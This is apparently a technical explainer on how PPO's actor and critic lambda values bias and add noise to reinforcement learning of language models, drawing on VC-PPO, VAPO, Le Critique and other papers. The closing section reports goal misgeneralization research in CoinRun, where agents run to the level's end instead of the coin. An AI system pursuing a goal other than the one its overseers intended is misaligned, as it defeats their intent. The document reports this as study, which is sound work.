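The inflation follows from the formula, but the last step of the explanation doesn't. Suppose the critic's prediction climbs evenly by 1 over an answer of 2,000 tokens. Each TD error is then 0.0005 too high. At λ = 0.95, GAE in effect adds up about 20 of them, so nearly every token's advantage is too high by the same 0.01. (The early tokens can have a larger surplus only if the prediction climbs fastest at the start.)

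A surplus like this can't shorten an answer by itself. The update changes the probability of the token at position 50 relative to the other tokens the model could have written there, not relative to the token at position 1,500. If all the possible tokens at position 50 get the same surplus, the surplus is a baseline and drops out of the expected update.

### Ending the answer to escape a low prediction

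Yuan and colleagues don't take the argument further, so what follows is inferred from the error formula. A pessimistic critic pushes the actor towards ending the episode, and here only the token that closes the answer can end it. Every other token leads to more unfinished text, whose value the critic underestimates.

Suppose the model can close its answer now and earn 0.3 on average, or reason for another 100 tokens and earn 0.5. The critic predicts 0.1 for all unfinished text. At λ = 0.95, the outcome weight 100 tokens from the end is 0.006, so the score for continuing is 0.006 × 0.5 + 0.994 × 0.1, or about 0.10. Closing the answer scores 0.3, so the actor learns to close it. The score for continuing depends on how many tokens remain:

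| Tokens to the end if the model continues | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

At λ = 0.95, the actor favors continuing only when the end is at most 14 tokens away. At λ = 0.99, the limit is 69 tokens. At λ = 1, the actor favors continuing at any distance, even though the critic's error is just as large.

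This also explains why the damage showed up as a change in length. If the critic's error depends only on the position in the answer, it is the same for all tokens that don't affect the answer's length, so it cancels among them. The actor then inherits only a preference about when to stop.

The actor can benefit from the critic's error well before the end. A token that opens a concluding sentence leads to text that looks more finished, which the copied critic rates higher. At λ = 0.95, the score of such a token 100 steps before the end depends almost entirely on those ratings. The verifier's result outweighs the critic's ratings only for the last 14 tokens, so the actor can learn to wrap up even when the conclusion is wrong.

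Stopping immediately looks attractive only if the critic rates unfinished text below what a hasty answer earns. On competition problems, a hasty answer earns close to −1, the worst score the verifier gives. A critic copied from a reward model can predict even lower values because its scores aren't tied to the verifier's range. *VAPO* mentions reward models with scores from −4 to 4. If the critic predicts −2 for half-finished reasoning, even an answer that is certain to be wrong looks like a gain of 1.

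*Best Practice Critic Optimization* gives some support for this. In its tests, a critic with an ordinary, unbounded output predicted values outside the 0-to-1 range of the rewards, and training at an actor lambda of 0.99 was unstable. Forcing the output into that range removed the extreme predictions and let the training reward approach 1.

Once answers start to shrink, the critic gets less of the evidence that would correct it, as happened when the robot stopped visiting the hallway. Corrections also travel back slowly at a critic lambda of 0.95. The verifier's reward would take about 200 updates to reach the critic's estimates at the start of a 4,000-token answer.

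A run with the same copied critic and an actor lambda of 1 could separate the two explanations. If inflated advantages for early tokens were enough to shorten answers, this run would also collapse. If the closing token's escape is the cause, the run would be noisy but have no consistent push towards short answers. Neither ByteDance paper reports such a run.

### When a critic makes answers longer

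Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, predict the opposite effect for a model that keeps failing. Assuming that the critic's prediction barely changes from one token to the next, they conclude that PPO with λ below 1 favours shorter answers when the reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, with a reward of −0.5 every time, and the actor's loss fell as the answers grew longer.

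Their conclusion is easy to check for a critic that predicts the same number c everywhere. All TD errors before the last are zero, so a token n steps from the reward r has an advantage of λⁿ⁻¹(r − c). If r is below c, the advantage is negative but shrinks with distance, and the actor gains by putting off the end. If r is above c, it gains by getting there sooner. (The measured loss is weaker evidence than the algebra. With a constant negative reward, the average loss falls as answers get longer simply because of how it is computed, whether or not the updates are what lengthens them.)

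ByteDance's model presumably got most problems wrong at first and earned −1 for each, so on this account its answers should have grown longer. They shrank, so its critic can't have been flat over whole answers, even if its predictions changed very little from token to token. In the 2,000-token example, the prediction climbs by only 0.0005 per token. In Fatemi and colleagues' formula for the average loss, an outcome of size 1 contributes 1/(2,000 × 0.05) = 0.01. Steps of 0.0005 can contribute up to 0.0005/0.05 = 0.01, so the term they treat as a small error can be as large as the one they keep.

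Both cases fit the rule that, when λ is below 1, the actor learns to stop early if the critic's value for the unfinished text is lower than the reward for stopping now, and to continue if it is higher.

A flat critic is also a fairly safe starting point. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports that random starting values destabilized its training of a multi-turn agent, because they could lie outside the range of possible returns, 0 to 1. Starting the critic at a constant 0.1 prevented the collapse, and learning went faster because updates to the actor could begin at once. This constant prediction gives every token a positive advantage after a success and a slightly negative one after a failure, so the signs are right from the first batch.

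The same paper found that when an episode hit its length limit, treating the remaining return as zero worked better than bootstrapping from the critic. Lee's mask prevents this supposed mistake. It may have been safer here because an agent that runs out of time has usually failed, and a known pessimistic value is better than an unreliable prediction.

### Repairing the critic

Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO and called the result value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). The first is critic pretraining, in which the critic learns from sampled returns while the actor stays frozen. The critic's loss fell quickly at first, which the team interprets as the critic adjusting to the verifier's scale, and then slowly as it learned which text leads to success. After pretraining, the answers no longer collapsed.

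The other change raises the critic's lambda to 1 but keeps the actor's lower, because at 0.95 the critic's targets for early tokens consist almost entirely of its own predictions.

The table gives percentage scores for answers of up to about 8,000 tokens. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces is a programming contest site. The last four rows all use a pretrained critic and a critic lambda of 1.

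| Run | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| Critic pretraining alone | 29.4 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| Critic pretraining and critic lambda 1 | 41.9 | 48.6 | 11.4 |
| Actor lambda 0.9 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| Actor lambda 0.95 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| Actor lambda 0.99 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| Actor lambda 1 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

Pretraining had a large effect and is the change most directly related to the collapse. In a separate comparison of pretraining lengths, 50 steps led to an AIME score of 20.6, 100 steps to 30.1 and 150 steps to 25.1. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop at 150 steps to overfitting.

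The contribution of the critic lambda is much less certain, because the run with pretraining alone and the run with an actor lambda of 1 have the same results on everything except Codeforces. Both scored 29.4 on AIME, solved 66.7% of the AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts, and scored 46.9 on GPQA. The full method likewise matches the run with an actor lambda of 0.99 on AIME and Codeforces, although the paper gives the full method's actor lambda as 0.95.

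One possible explanation is that "without separate lambdas" meant a lambda of 1 for both actor and critic. In that case, the rise from 29.4 to 41.9 came from lowering the actor lambda, and the table has no run that shows the effect of raising the critic lambda. Another is that someone copied figures into the wrong row, and the paper doesn't show which is correct.

The differences among λ = 0.95, λ = 0.99 and the full method are too small to mean much. The figures for 32 attempts are nearly all multiples of one thirtieth, so the test probably had 30 problems. If the main score averages the same 32 attempts at each problem, scores of 41.3 and 41.9 differ by about six correct answers out of 960. The gap between λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 is about twelve points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

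In a longer run with up to 16,000 tokens of context, VC-PPO scored 48.8 on AIME, compared with 38.9 for GRPO (group relative policy optimization) under the same conditions. GRPO has no critic. It has the model answer each question several times and scores each answer by its reward minus the group's average.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives independent evidence against the default. On a mathematics benchmark, PPO with λ = 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO, while PPO with λ = 1 came close to GRPO. This seems to conflict with the last row of the table, where an actor lambda of 1 did badly. Both results can hold if DeepSeek's single λ also applied to the critic, because raising it would then have improved the critic's training too.

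### The claim that any critic will do

Yuan and colleagues justify separate lambdas with a short proof. They write the advantage estimate as a weighted average of bootstrapped returns, minus the critic's prediction for the current state. They then drop that prediction because it is a baseline, and conclude that "plugging in an arbitrary value function does not introduce additional bias".

The step is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the returns still contain the critic's predictions for later states, and the token the model has just written affects which later states it reaches. In the stopping example, suppose the model ends its answer half the time. With a correct critic, the expected update towards continuing is 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.05. With the arbitrary critic that predicts 0.1, the update reverses to 0.25 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.05.

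When the actor's lambda is below 1, the claim holds only if the critic's errors cancel between tokens. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* uses the same separate lambdas but warns that an actor lambda below 1 biases the advantages unless the critic is exact in every visited state. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a formal proposition about the same bias for agents that write over many turns.

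A narrower version of the claim is sound. Giving the critic its own lambda adds no new term to the error formula, which contains only the actor lambda and the critic's errors. The critic lambda affects the actor only by changing the size of those errors. This narrower claim is enough to justify the method, and it is the only version consistent with the rest of the paper, which attributes the collapse to a badly initialized critic that biased the actor's advantages.

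### A lambda that rises with length

At a fixed λ of 0.95, GAE adds up the equivalent of 20 TD errors whether the answer has 100 tokens or 10,000. *VAPO* makes that number proportional to the length l of the answer. The weights λ⁰ + λ¹ + λ² + … add up to about 1/(1 − λ), and setting this equal to αl gives

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. Other papers call this length-adaptive GAE. With α = 0.05, as in *VAPO*, the sum covers about 5% of the answer. An answer of 400 tokens gets the usual λ of 0.95, one of 2,000 tokens gets 0.99, and one of 8,000 gets 0.9975. The rule applies to the actor, and the critic lambda stays at 1.

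The method combines this rule with critic pretraining, separate lambdas and four changes unrelated to lambda, such as looser clipping when a token's probability rises. Like VC-PPO, it starts from a Qwen 32B model. Yue and colleagues removed one change at a time and measured the average score on the 2024 AIME over 32 attempts:

| Run | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
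| VAPO without separate lambdas | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive lambda | 45 |
| VAPO in full | 60 |

Removing any of the other four changes left a score between 46 and 55. The full method reached 60 to 61 in three separate runs, so the larger gaps are probably not noise. (The single-change comparisons don't add up to the total, since the changes help each other.)

Without pretraining, the model scored 11 and failed in the same way as plain PPO, even though its critic was learning from sampled returns, the fastest way to remove its bias. The actor evidently learned to stop early before the critic had recovered. This failure also means that the length-adaptive rule gives no protection against a bad critic. When λ is fixed, the outcome weight at the first token grows as answers get shorter, so the verifier gradually regains influence. Under the rule, λ falls with length, and that weight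 stays near zero.

The score of 33 is better evidence for a critic lambda of 1 than any result in the VC-PPO table, although *VAPO* doesn't state which lambda the actor and critic shared in that run.

The rule would bias the advantage estimates even with a perfect critic. The proof that GAE with a perfect critic is unbiased assumes that each TD error has a weight fixed in advance, but here the weight depends on the answer's final length, which isn't known until the answer ends. Suppose a perfect critic predicts 0.5, and 50 tokens later the attempt is equally likely to be heading for success at a total of 1,000 tokens or failure at 2,000. The prediction then rises or falls by 0.5, and with a fixed λ the two cases would cancel on average. But λ is 0.98 for the short answer and 0.99 for the long one, so the rise has a weight of 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36 and the fall has a weight of 0.61. A token that leads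 to this point therefore gets an advantage that is 0.06 too low on average.

That direction of error is probably typical for mathematics, since wrong answers tend to be longer. Fatemi and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 problems and found that its correct answers averaged 3,204 tokens and its incorrect ones 10,436. The *VAPO* experiments don't isolate the effect, and the ablation suggests that the rule's benefits outweigh it.

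### How much of the answer learns from the critic

The length-adaptive rule might look like a way to free the actor from the critic. At α = 0.05 it does so only slightly. The outcome weight of a token at distance d from the end is

(1 − 20/l)ᵈ ≈ e^(−20d/l)

The weight on the verifier's reward is one half at 3.5% of the answer's length from the end. So in an 8,000-token answer, the reward makes up at least half of the outcome-plus-critic average for the last 277 tokens, compared with the last 14 at a fixed λ of 0.95. The weight is 0.00005 halfway through the answer and two billionths at the first token. It averages 5% over the answer.

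Later users of the rule chose much larger values of α. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* found that 0.4 gave the best trade-off in its small-scale study. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used 1.5 in a method that also went into training the open model GLM-5.2. The table gives the outcome weight for long answers at each setting:

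| Share of the answer still to come | α = 0.05 (*VAPO*) | α = 0.4 (*Best Practice Critic Optimization*) | α = 1.5 (Hou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 25% | 0.007 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.00005 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| 100% (first token) | 0.000000002 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.73 |

Hou and colleagues also kept the critic accurate by pretraining it on much more data, freezing part of its network to steady its training, and updating it twice for every update to the actor. Their agents alternate between writing text and reading what a tool returns. Hou and colleagues skip the tool's text when adding up TD errors, since the model didn't write it. Measuring length in turns instead of tokens, with λ set from the number of turns, did worse after 400 training steps (at best 87.3% on AIME 2025, against 89.8%).

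At α = 0.05, then, the actor learns almost only from the critic on most tokens. It still outscored two critic-free methods trained from the same base model, GRPO at 47 and its refinement DAPO at 50. Yue and colleagues' other changes account for part of that lead, but the method still scored at least 46 with any one of them removed. In the VC-PPO table, an actor lambda of 0.95 beat a lambda of 1 by twelve points, although at 0.95 the verifier's reward barely affects tokens before the last few dozen.

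Even with a tiny outcome weight, the actor still learns from the reward through the critic, which in both methods learns from the verifier's results at every token and averages them over many answers. An actor at λ = 1 gets the result of one answer and applies it to thousands of tokens, most of which had little to do with it. The critic's signal is less noisy and can single out the passage where the answer went wrong, but only if the critic judges passages accurately. *TPPO* gives an example of a critic that predicted a rise of 0.036 across a passage where the chance of success fell.

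Relying even more heavily on the critic can help where its predictions are accurate. Wen and colleagues replaced the reward with the critic's predictions only where the critic had proved accurate, and they beat GRPO's best score of 18.5% on olympiad proofs with 2.5 times less computation for generating text.

More answers per update reduce noise but not bias, so the amount of data also matters. Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics and compared GRPO with PPO at several values of α. With 4 or 16 answers per update, the best version of PPO led GRPO by about 2 to 3 points. GRPO was ahead of PPO with α = 0.1, which gives the first token an outcome weight of 0.00005, at 1,024 or more answers per update.

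The critic also has to keep learning. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) froze a critic partway through an ordinary PPO run and continued training the actor with the critic's predictions as its only reward. The actor first rose above the level PPO reached with real rewards, then lost the gain.

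## What changes when lambda is near one

With λ = 1 and complete episodes, the critic is only a baseline, so the actor's expected update is correct even if the critic is wrong everywhere. The critic's errors affect only the noise in the updates, but that noise can be large enough to keep the actor from learning.

### What a wrong critic still costs

Suppose an answer earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the critic predicts b. The average squared size of the score R − b is

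p(1 − p) + (p − b)²

The first term comes from randomness in the outcome, and the second is the critic's squared error. With p = 0.5, the sum is 0.25 for an accurate critic. For a critic that predicts −2, as one copied from a reward model might, it is 0.25 + 6.25 = 6.5. The scores are 26 times as noisy, so the actor needs roughly 26 times as much data to learn equally reliably.

With limited data, an unbiased actor can also learn the wrong thing. Suppose the robot at the fork now turns left only 5% of the time and trains at λ = 1 on batches of 20 episodes. With an accurate critic, which predicts 5.155 at the fork, the average update per episode is +0.147, towards the left turn. With a critic that predicts 0, it is also +0.147. The individual updates differ a great deal:

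| What happens in the episode | Chance | Update, accurate critic | Update, critic predicts 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 95% | +0.008 | −0.25 |
| Left turn, dock works | 2.5% | +10.5 | +15.4 |
| Left turn, dock dead | 2.5% | −4.9 | 0 |

With the critic that predicts 0, every right turn makes the next right turn more likely, and only a rare success at the dock offsets this. A batch of 20 episodes contains no such success 60% of the time, and then the whole batch pushes the robot toward turning right. With the accurate critic, a batch pushes it the wrong way about 25% of the time. An actor can drift far in the wrong direction before the rare successes occur, even though its average update is correct.

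### How much noise a lower lambda removes

Yuan and colleagues write the variance of the advantage estimate as a weighted sum of the TD errors' variances, plus covariance terms. The TD error l steps later has weight λ²ˡ. They argue that a lower λ reduces the variance of the estimate by shrinking the contribution of later TD errors.

With a perfect critic, each TD error averages zero whatever came before it, so the covariances are zero and the effect of λ is easy to calculate. Suppose an answer of 8,192 tokens succeeds half the time, each token contributes equally to the variance in the outcome, and the first token raises the chance of success by 0.01. The last column gives the number of sampled answers needed for the noise in the average score to fall to 0.01.

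| λ | Outcome weight at the first token | Variance left, relative to λ = 1 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2,500 |
| 0.999888 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 1,150 |
| 0.999 | 0.0003 | 0.06 | 150 |
| 0.99 | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | 0.006 | 15 |

Because the critic is perfect, the average score is right in every row, and lowering λ costs nothing.

If the critic instead predicts the same number everywhere, the first token's whole score is proportional to its outcome weight. Lowering λ then shrinks the noise and the difference between good and bad tokens by the same factor, so the actor needs just as many answers to tell them apart. The benefit of a λ below 1 therefore depends on how well the critic's predictions track the course of an answer. The harm also depends on the critic, because strong but wrong predictions bias the update.

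### Critics that see the solution

At λ = 1, one can improve the critic without any risk to the actor's objective. *Le Critique*, published by Mistral AI in August 2026, is an extreme example. Its "privileged" critics read information that the actor can't see, such as the correct answer.

Giving the critic extra information doesn't change the actor's expected update, as long as that information tells nothing about the actor's next token beyond what the text so far already tells. The reason is the same as for any baseline. Given the text so far and the extra information, the critic's prediction is the same for every token the actor might write next. A reference answer meets the condition, and so do other answers to the same problem, with their rewards, because the model wrote them independently. The answer's own later tokens and reward don't. A critic that saw the reward could predict it exactly,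 and every advantage would be zero.

GRPO's group average technically breaks the rule because it includes the answer's own reward. This is harmless, since it only multiplies every advantage by (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of answers per problem.

*Le Critique* compares three baselines with the actor lambda and critic lambda both set to 1: the group average, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic. The actor is always a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Reasoning Gym is a collection of computer-generated puzzles. In CodeIO, the model predicts a program's output or finds an input that produces a given output. In Sudoku, the model fills in one cell per turn.

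| Task | What the privileged critic sees | Answers per problem | Ordinary critic compared with the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | The correct answer | 1 | No group to average |
| Reasoning Gym | The correct answer | 8 | Better |
| CodeIO | The other three answers and their rewards | 4 | Slightly worse |
| Sudoku | The solved grid | 4 | Much worse |

The privileged critic did best in all four settings. It helped least on Reasoning Gym with groups of eight, and most on Sudoku. A partly filled grid can look fine long after a wrong digit has made it unsolvable. An ordinary critic therefore has to solve much of the puzzle to evaluate the actor's progress, while a critic with the solution only has to compare the grid with it.

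The team measured how well the critics fit using explained variance. At λ = 1 the prediction error R − V is the advantage, so explained variance is the share of the variance in rewards that the critic removes from the actor's scores. The privileged critic had a higher explained variance than the ordinary one in every setting, and the settings with the smallest and largest gaps also had the smallest and largest gains in reward. Explained variance was misleading for judging inherited bias, but it is a better measure here because the critic's only function is to remove noise. However, a group average also removes the noise due to a problem's difficulty.

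These experiments have only two or three runs per setting. The comparison with the group average favours the critics in one respect, because the runs with a critic had two extra eight-GPU machines to train and run it. The two kinds of critic had identical resources, so the comparison between them is fairer. The scores are rewards on the training problems, so they can't show the early peak in test accuracy that *Best Practice Critic Optimization* found with such a critic.

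### Why an unbiased actor fell behind

The Sudoku result is a clear example of how noise can reduce what an actor learns. The actor with the ordinary critic learned much less than the one with the group average, even though both give the plain policy gradient the same expected value.

One might blame a critic that never learned to judge Sudoku grids, but a further experiment in *Le Critique* points to the early part of training. A method called TETHER uses as its baseline a mixture of the other answers' average reward and the critic's prediction:

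baseline = (1 − ρ) × average of the other answers + ρ × V

Training starts at ρ = 0, so the critic has no influence at first. After each batch, the program finds the ρ that would have predicted the rewards best and moves the running value of ρ 5% of the way towards it. Each batch uses the ρ from earlier batches, so an answer's own reward can't influence its baseline.

TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested (Reasoning Gym with groups of eight, CodeIO, Sudoku and a set of formal mathematics problems). It beat the group average on Reasoning Gym and the mathematics problems, matched it on CodeIO, and trailed it on Sudoku, though by less than the ordinary critic did.

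Sudoku was also where ρ settled at its highest value, so by the end the critic was a better predictor relative to the group average there than on any other task. The actor that relied on the critic alone had still done worst. *Le Critique* attributes the actor's poor result to a slow start that compounded, because the critic had received only 20 updates before the actor began to learn and was still poor. The actor and the critic learn from the same answers, so an actor that learns little early on also gives its critic few successes to learn from.

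At the first token, a critic does worse than the average of the K − 1 other answers if its errors are larger. That average is a noisy estimate of the problem's difficulty, and its error adds p(1 − p)/(K − 1) to the mean squared score. With p = 0.5, its typical error is 0.29 for groups of four and 0.19 for groups of eight. The critic has an advantage later in the answer. If the attempt has gone wrong and has only a 5% chance of success, a critic that predicts this gives a mean squared score of about 0.05, while a baseline of 0.5 gives 0.25.

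### Slightly below one

*Le Critique* advises against a lower λ for language models because it introduces bias by making the actor depend on the critic. But in its own test on Reasoning Gym, an actor λ of 0.999888 gave clearly higher rewards than 1 with both the ordinary and the privileged critic, over two runs each.

That λ noticeably reduces the reward's weight over a long answer, but the reward still has a large effect on the score. The outcome weight at the first token is 0.80 for an answer of 2,000 tokens and 0.50 for one at the task's limit of 6,144 tokens. The privileged critic's guarantee no longer holds exactly, because its predictions for later text now enter the score. Any errors it makes when using the reference answer can therefore bias the actor.

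In the sweep by Yuan and colleagues, an actor λ of 1 did worse than 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, so they recommend a λ of at least 0.95 but below 1. The two papers give opposite advice, but their measurements don't conflict, because each found that some λ below 1 beat 1 and neither tested the other's range. The region in between matters because the outcome starts to reach the early tokens there. *Le Critique* points out that earlier studies mostly compared 1 with much smaller values and could easily have missed it.

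It is still unclear why Yuan and colleagues could lower λ to 0.95 and still gain. Answer length isn't the reason, since the maximum was about the same in their sweep as in the Reasoning Gym test. Their rewards were −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, which doubles the noise but also doubles the differences between good and bad tokens. Their batches were probably larger than those in *Le Critique*, which should have helped λ = 1 by averaging out noise. Their paper doesn't give a batch size, but *VAPO*, from the same company a month later, used 8,192 answers per batch in its plain PPO run, compared with 64 or 128 in *Le Critique*.

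The critic is a more likely cause. Yuan and colleagues pretrained theirs, so it could already partly predict which passages lead to success when the actor began learning from it. With such a critic, a low λ removes noise without removing the signal. A poor critic could explain why PPO did much worse at λ = 0.95 than at λ = 1 in *DeepSeek-R1*.

The length of training may matter too. Yuan and colleagues justify a lower actor lambda by the need to converge quickly on a limited budget, but their scores don't show whether the λ = 1 run would have caught up with more training.

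### Sweeps on simulated robots

The usual range for λ comes from Schulman and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, which gave the best results with λ between 0.92 and 0.99. Their cart-pole batches held 20 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They trained the biped on 50,000 steps per batch, with nine runs per setting, and it had a fast, stable gait after 1,000 batches.

They tested less on the harder tasks, because each run took about four hours on a 32-core machine. For a four-legged robot, they compared λ = 0, λ = 0.96 and a baseline that depended only on the time step, with batches of 200,000 steps and five runs each, and 0.96 did best. They reported no λ between 0.96 and 1 for this robot or for the biped learning to stand up, so although the results show that a critic helped, they give little evidence about the best λ.

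In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) later compared values of λ over the whole course of learning. They trained a simulated walker that began some episodes lying on the ground and had to get up before it could walk. Low values of λ gave fast progress at first, and high values gave better final results. The walker learned faster early on with λ = 0.97 than with λ = 1, though λ = 1 still did well in the end.

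Their explanation is that a poor policy can improve by moving in almost any roughly right direction, so biased updates with little noise work better than unbiased but noisy ones. Once the policy is good, the remaining improvements are small and a biased update misses them. Their training method probably made noise more harmful than usual, because it scales every update to change the policy by the same amount, even when the batch is noisy.

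On this account, one would start with a low λ and raise it, as the heuristic-guided method of Cheng and colleagues does. This is risky for language models. ByteDance's runs at λ = 0.95 failed at the start of training, when the critic was least accurate, and TETHER did better by relying on the critic less at first and more later. The walker receives a reward at every step, so its critic can learn a lot from the first few batches. A language model's critic gets one reward per answer, though a long pretraining phase can make up for this.

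These sweeps also used update rules older than PPO, or close relatives of those rules, and networks far smaller than today's, so the ranges they found may not carry over to current robot training.

### Setting the outcome weight directly

Recent training recipes for language models have moved much closer to 1 than the old default. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, describe a mathematics model with one billion parameters whose final round of reinforcement learning used a critic lambda of 1 and an actor lambda of

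λ = 0.5^(1/L)

where L is the length of the answer. The first token then has an outcome weight of about one half at any length. For an answer of 30,000 tokens, λ is 0.999977. The 0.999888 that worked on Reasoning Gym would leave an outcome weight of only 3.5% at that length. Hou and colleagues' setting, α = 1.5, also comes to about one half at the first token.

Prignano and colleagues trained the critic for 501 updates with the actor frozen, then gave it two updates for each actor update. They also left out problems that the actor always or never solved, so that the critic would learn to follow the course of an answer rather than just recognize difficult problems. After 59 actor updates, the score on AIME 2026 rose from 91.35% to 94.01%, and the average answer grew from about 21,000 tokens to about 30,000. The model therefore avoided the early stopping that inherited bias caused at ByteDance,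 although a higher length limit may have contributed to the growth. The team attributes the result to the critic combined with a better starting model. They did not compare the setting with λ = 1, so the result shows that it works but not whether it is the best choice.

### How the critic can still affect the actor at lambda one

Setting λ to 1 makes the critic a pure baseline only when the data contains whole episodes. If a rollout (the recorded part of an episode) stops early, the critic's prediction for the last state still enters the advantage estimate. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.999, that prediction has a weight of 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95 for an action 50 steps before the cut.

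For such an action, raising λ from 0.95 to 1 barely reduces the critic's total influence. At λ = 0.95, the prediction at the cut has a weight of 0.08 and the 49 predictions before it share 0.90, for a total of 0.98. At λ = 1, the prediction at the cut has all the weight, which is 0.95. An error shared by all 50 predictions therefore does almost as much harm at λ = 1 as at λ = 0.95, while an error only at the cut does about twelve times as much.

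If the rollout stops before the end of path B, the data contains no reward for B, so B scores the critic's 1.3 instead of its true 0.8 at every λ from 0 to 1. The actor will then prefer B to path A, which scores 1.0.

Language-model training often avoids this problem by treating the length limit as part of the task. In Prignano and colleagues' runs, an answer earns 1 if it ends with a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so an answer cut off by the limit counts as a failure and its episode is complete. The problem returns when a method scores unfinished answers, as Wen and colleagues did with their 10,000-token continuations. *Le Critique* similarly suggests that future critics could be used to update the actor before a long episode has finished. An actor trained that way depends on the critic at any value of λ.

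Critic errors can also affect the actor through the rules that limit the size of updates. Prignano and colleagues skip a token if its probability has changed by more than 0.15 since the model wrote the answer and the update would push it further in the same direction. The direction of the update depends on the sign of the advantage, which depends on the baseline.

Suppose the model chooses between two equally good tokens, each of which leads to success 80% of the time, and the probability of one has risen from 50% to 70%. Without the rule, the average update to this preference is zero, whatever the critic predicts. With the rule, it is −0.067 if the critic correctly predicts 0.8, and −0.105 if it predicts 0.5. The rule pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour, as intended, but the critic's error makes the pull 56% stronger. *Le Critique* uses a rule from the same family, on answers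 that may be up to eight updates old. Its statement that a privileged critic can't change the expected objective is therefore exact for the plain policy gradient and approximate for the training it reports.

The last route is through the early layers that the actor and critic share in some agents. Training the critic changes these layers, and so changes the actor directly, without going through the advantages. For such networks, the 2017 PPO paper adds the critic's squared error to the actor's objective, as in its Atari experiments.

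Suppose the shared layers of the robot's network output 2 at the fork. The actor multiplies this by 0.5 and passes the result, 1, through the logistic curve, which gives a 73.1% chance of turning left. The critic multiplies the same 2 by 2.5 and predicts 5, but the true value for this policy is 7.27. Training the critic raises both its multiplier and the shared output. With a step size of 0.01, the shared output rises by 0.057, which raises the chance of turning left to 73.7%, whether or not left turns have scored well. If the actor's multiplier had been −0.5, the same correction would have made the robot turn left less often.

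The critic's push on the shared layers doesn't pass through an advantage estimate, so λ doesn't change its form. The push depends on the critic's training error, so it persists even when the critic is right on average. With a critic lambda of 1, noise in the returns pulls the shared layers in different directions from batch to batch. The push has no inherent tendency to steer the actor towards states with high value estimates.

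Schulman and colleagues kept the actor and critic as separate networks in 2015. They found shared layers attractive because they expected both to benefit from learning the same features of the input, but convergence was an open problem. The language-model recipes of Yuan and colleagues, Prignano and colleagues, and *Le Critique* also train the critic as a separate model. In the last two, the critic starts as a copy of the actor with a new output layer, but later updates to one don't change the other.

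## Whether actor and critic end up pursuing different goals

A lower λ makes the actor rely more on the critic, so a low λ might give the actor the critic's goals and a high λ might let it develop others. In the clearest known case of an actor and critic disagreeing, which comes from a video game, λ was 0.95, but the critic still supplied most of the score for most actions.

### The coin and the end wall

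CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, gets past monsters and pits, and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which ends the level. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right, beside the end wall. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting it only by accident.

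Safety researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. The designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, but going for the coin and going for the end of the level earned the same reward on every training level, so the data couldn't favour one over the other. The team uses "pursues" to mean only that describing the agent as having a certain goal helps predict its behaviour, whether or not the network represents that goal anywhere.

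Two other groups found the same behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged over ten training runs. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's reward hardly changed, so it had been hitting coins by chance. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that a trained agent got the coin on 59.13% of 50,000 altered levels. A program that chose at random among three kinds of move to the right got it on 55.50%. Armstrong's group thinks the trained agent's small lead probably comes from avoiding monsters and getting stuck less often.

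Armstrong and colleagues also show their agent jumping against the end wall while the coin lies in view behind it. This could equally be an actor whose goal is to reach the wall or one that just keeps going right, since the two look the same as long as the wall is solid.

### What the critic valued

Koch and colleagues also tested the critic in the expanded 2022 version of their paper. They took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the critic's predictions. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

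They also computed which pixels most affected the critic's output, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. This method is cruder because the sign of the effect is often hard to interpret, and they concede that on this evidence alone the coin might still matter somewhat. The averages over images are better evidence that the critic had learned to value the end of the level.

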